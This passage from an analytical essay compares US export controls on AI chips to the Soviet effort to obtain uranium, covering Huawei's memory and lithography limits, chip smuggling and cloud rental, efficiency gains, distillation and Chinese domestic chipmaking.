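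The hard limit on Huawei is the number of chips it can make. Chinese firms produce little high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei has designed one version of its newest chip, the 950PR, around slower memory that is easier to get. Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the total computing power of the chips it makes could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Poor uranium ore did not impose a comparable limit on the Soviet Union, which could mine more of it by adding workers.أdding workers does not raise a memory factory's output if the factory lacks the machines.

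### Smuggled and rented chips

Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch estimates the true figure at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total compute.

Individual orders can be large. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cites a smuggler who reportedly handled servers with 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed for chips, some of which may have gone on to China.

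Trade statistics also support the claim that smuggling is substantial, but they cannot confirm the total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the smuggler's price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 64,000 H100s, a tenth of Epoch's median estimate. Most smuggled chips must therefore have taken other routes, unless the median is too high or the traders declared low values.

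The controls remain useful despite leaks on this scale. A few hundred thousand smuggled chips would matter greatly to a project with a fixed requirement, as the captured German oxide did in 1945. They matter less in a contest over total compute, because Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is about 35 times Epoch's median estimate of everything smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

Unlike uranium, chips can be rented and used from abroad. A developer in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia or Virginia, whereas Soviet engineers had to load uranium into Reactor A. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and several of them rent it out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent by then,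 which is an upper limit on what Chinese customers could use. Its lowest estimate is 670,000, and the range is too wide to tell whether China gets more compute by renting or by smuggling.

Rented compute is also easier to take away. The Trust could do nothing about ore once it had left for Elektrostal, but the owner of a data centre can see who its customers are and cut them off. The November rule gives data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Its effect will depend on whether operators can find out who ultimately owns a customer, and on whether Chinese companies can spread their work across enough sites to stay under the threshold.

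### Needing less compute

Soviet engineers eventually quadrupled the plutonium they obtained from each tonne of uranium. AI developers improve their efficiency much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure measures the cost of using a model to answer questions, and some of the fall comes from cheaper chips. It does not measure the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability, which is also falling.

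A simple calculation shows why such improvements limit what controls can do. Suppose the leader has *r* times as much compute as the follower, and the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor *e* each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

delay in years = ln *r* ÷ ln *e*

The United States has about seven times China's compute, according to Epoch's shares. If China had to rely on Huawei alone, the ratio of new supply would be closer to 25. The table gives the delay for both ratios, first assuming that training improves threefold a year and then assuming 13-fold, which is probably too fast.

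| Leader's advantage in compute | Threefold a year | 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 21 months | 9 months |
| 25 times | 35 months | 15 months |

The calculation assumes that each side puts the same fraction of its compute into its best model and that the follower learns the leader's methods at once. Neither assumption is quite true, but under them even a 25-fold advantage delays the follower in reaching a particular ability by one to three years. The leader also benefits from better methods and moves ahead during that time, so the gap between them can persist.

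A follower can also benefit from the leader's spending through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reported that an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official had a policy to defend, and the other two may have wanted to protect the developers' reputation, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

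Distillation plays roughly the same role in AI as espionage did in the Soviet bomb project, where it saved a year or two. But Soviet agents had to steal designs from a guarded laboratory, while AI companies sell almost anyone access to their models. Chip controls do nothing to stop this. A follower that relies only on distillation will probably stay behind the model it copies, because it needs that model's answers first.

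### China's own chipmakers

Chinese production has grown quickly under the controls. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that the research firm IDC tracks also increased their shipments. As Hugging Face notes, this growth correlates with tighter controls, but the correlation doesn't show how much of the growth the controls caused, because Beijing had wanted its own chip industry before 2022 and demand for AI chips was rising everywhere.

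Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence of its intentions. The H200 has about the same processing speed as the H100, so the 600,000 chips reportedly held in Hong Kong would have added about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei's entire output for 2026. Stalin's officials took all the uranium they could find, but the Chinese government held back foreign chips to protect the market for domestic ones, even though its own companies were short of compute. So the American controls are only one cause of the Chinese effort, and lifting them would not by itself make China dependent on Nvidia again, as some supporters of sales hope.

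Huawei's recent output has also depended on a limited foreign stock, as the Soviet project did in 1946. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Captured German uranium oxide supplied the Soviet project until mines in Central Asia and Saxony could replace it, and Huawei similarly needs Chinese factories to replace its foreign memory.

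Epoch forecasts that they will not do so in time. Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But its advantage in computing per unit of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these would give Nvidia about a 100-fold lead in total computing power in 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much memory as China made for Huawei that year, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

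The processors face a separate limit. SMIC, China's leading chip fabricator, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch does not expect Chinese versions until after 2030. Because SMIC lacks these machines, TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC can. Huawei plans to make up the difference by stacking layers of circuits, but it will not sell an AI chip built this way until 2030, while Nvidia expects to sell one in 2028.

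Epoch has better evidence, including the contents of Huawei chips, than the analysts who treated known uranium reserves as a ceiling. Its estimate also allows for Chinese expansion plans, but it could still be too low if Chinese engineers find a method that nobody has modelled. Orders for machines and materials would give an early sign, as the calcium from Bitterfeld did, though not everyone believed it.

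### Where ore and chips differ

The best argument for expecting chip controls to last longer than the uranium monopoly is that a country can't obtain lithography machines by prospecting, as it could uranium. A geologist with a radiation counter could turn an ignored vein in Saxony into reserves within months. A chip factory needs thousands of precise components and people with years of experience making them work together, and a shortage of any one component can hold up the rest.

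This difference favours control, but less decisively than it appears. Groves's 20-year forecast rested mainly on the same argument about industry, and was about 16 years too long. Epoch's claim is more modest because it covers only the next few years and compares factories that are already running. It would be a mistake to extend it to the 2040s.

Chips also lose their value as newer ones replace them. The uranium oxide in the tannery at Neustadt-Glewe was as useful in 1946 as when the Germans had seized it, but the H100 had fallen below 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, less than four years after it went on sale, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A rival that stockpiles or smuggles chips must keep doing so to hold its place, which gives the controls repeated chances to work. The Trust had no second chance after Soviet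 engineers filled Reactor A. Old chips still work, though, and better methods let their owners do more with them each year.

The rising compute requirement at the frontier helps chip controls only if the United States aims to have more and better AI than China, and only for as long as its lead in compute lasts. If it wants to keep China from ever building a system that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as design a new pathogen, it faces a fixed threshold like that of the first bomb, and the compute needed to cross it keeps falling. Published weights and distillation make this second aim harder still. Brodie's point that 2,000 bombs might be enough, however many the other side had, would apply to any such ability.

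Chips are small and give off no radiation, which makes them much easier to smuggle than ore. Western intelligence could learn about Wismut by counting railway wagons bound for Brest, but a few crates can hold chips worth millions of dollars. The largest data centres that use the chips are hard to hide, though that does not help an observer stop the chips on their way there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* cites an American campus with a planned supply of 960 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces.

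The Trust paid mining companies for the ore it wanted to deny to Moscow, whereas chip controls require Nvidia to give up sales. Nvidia's chief executive lobbied for months before Washington relaxed the rules on the H200. China can also retaliate with a chokepoint of its own. It cut off rare earth minerals and magnets that American industry needed, and SemiAnalysis reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described renewed Nvidia sales as a concession to get them back.
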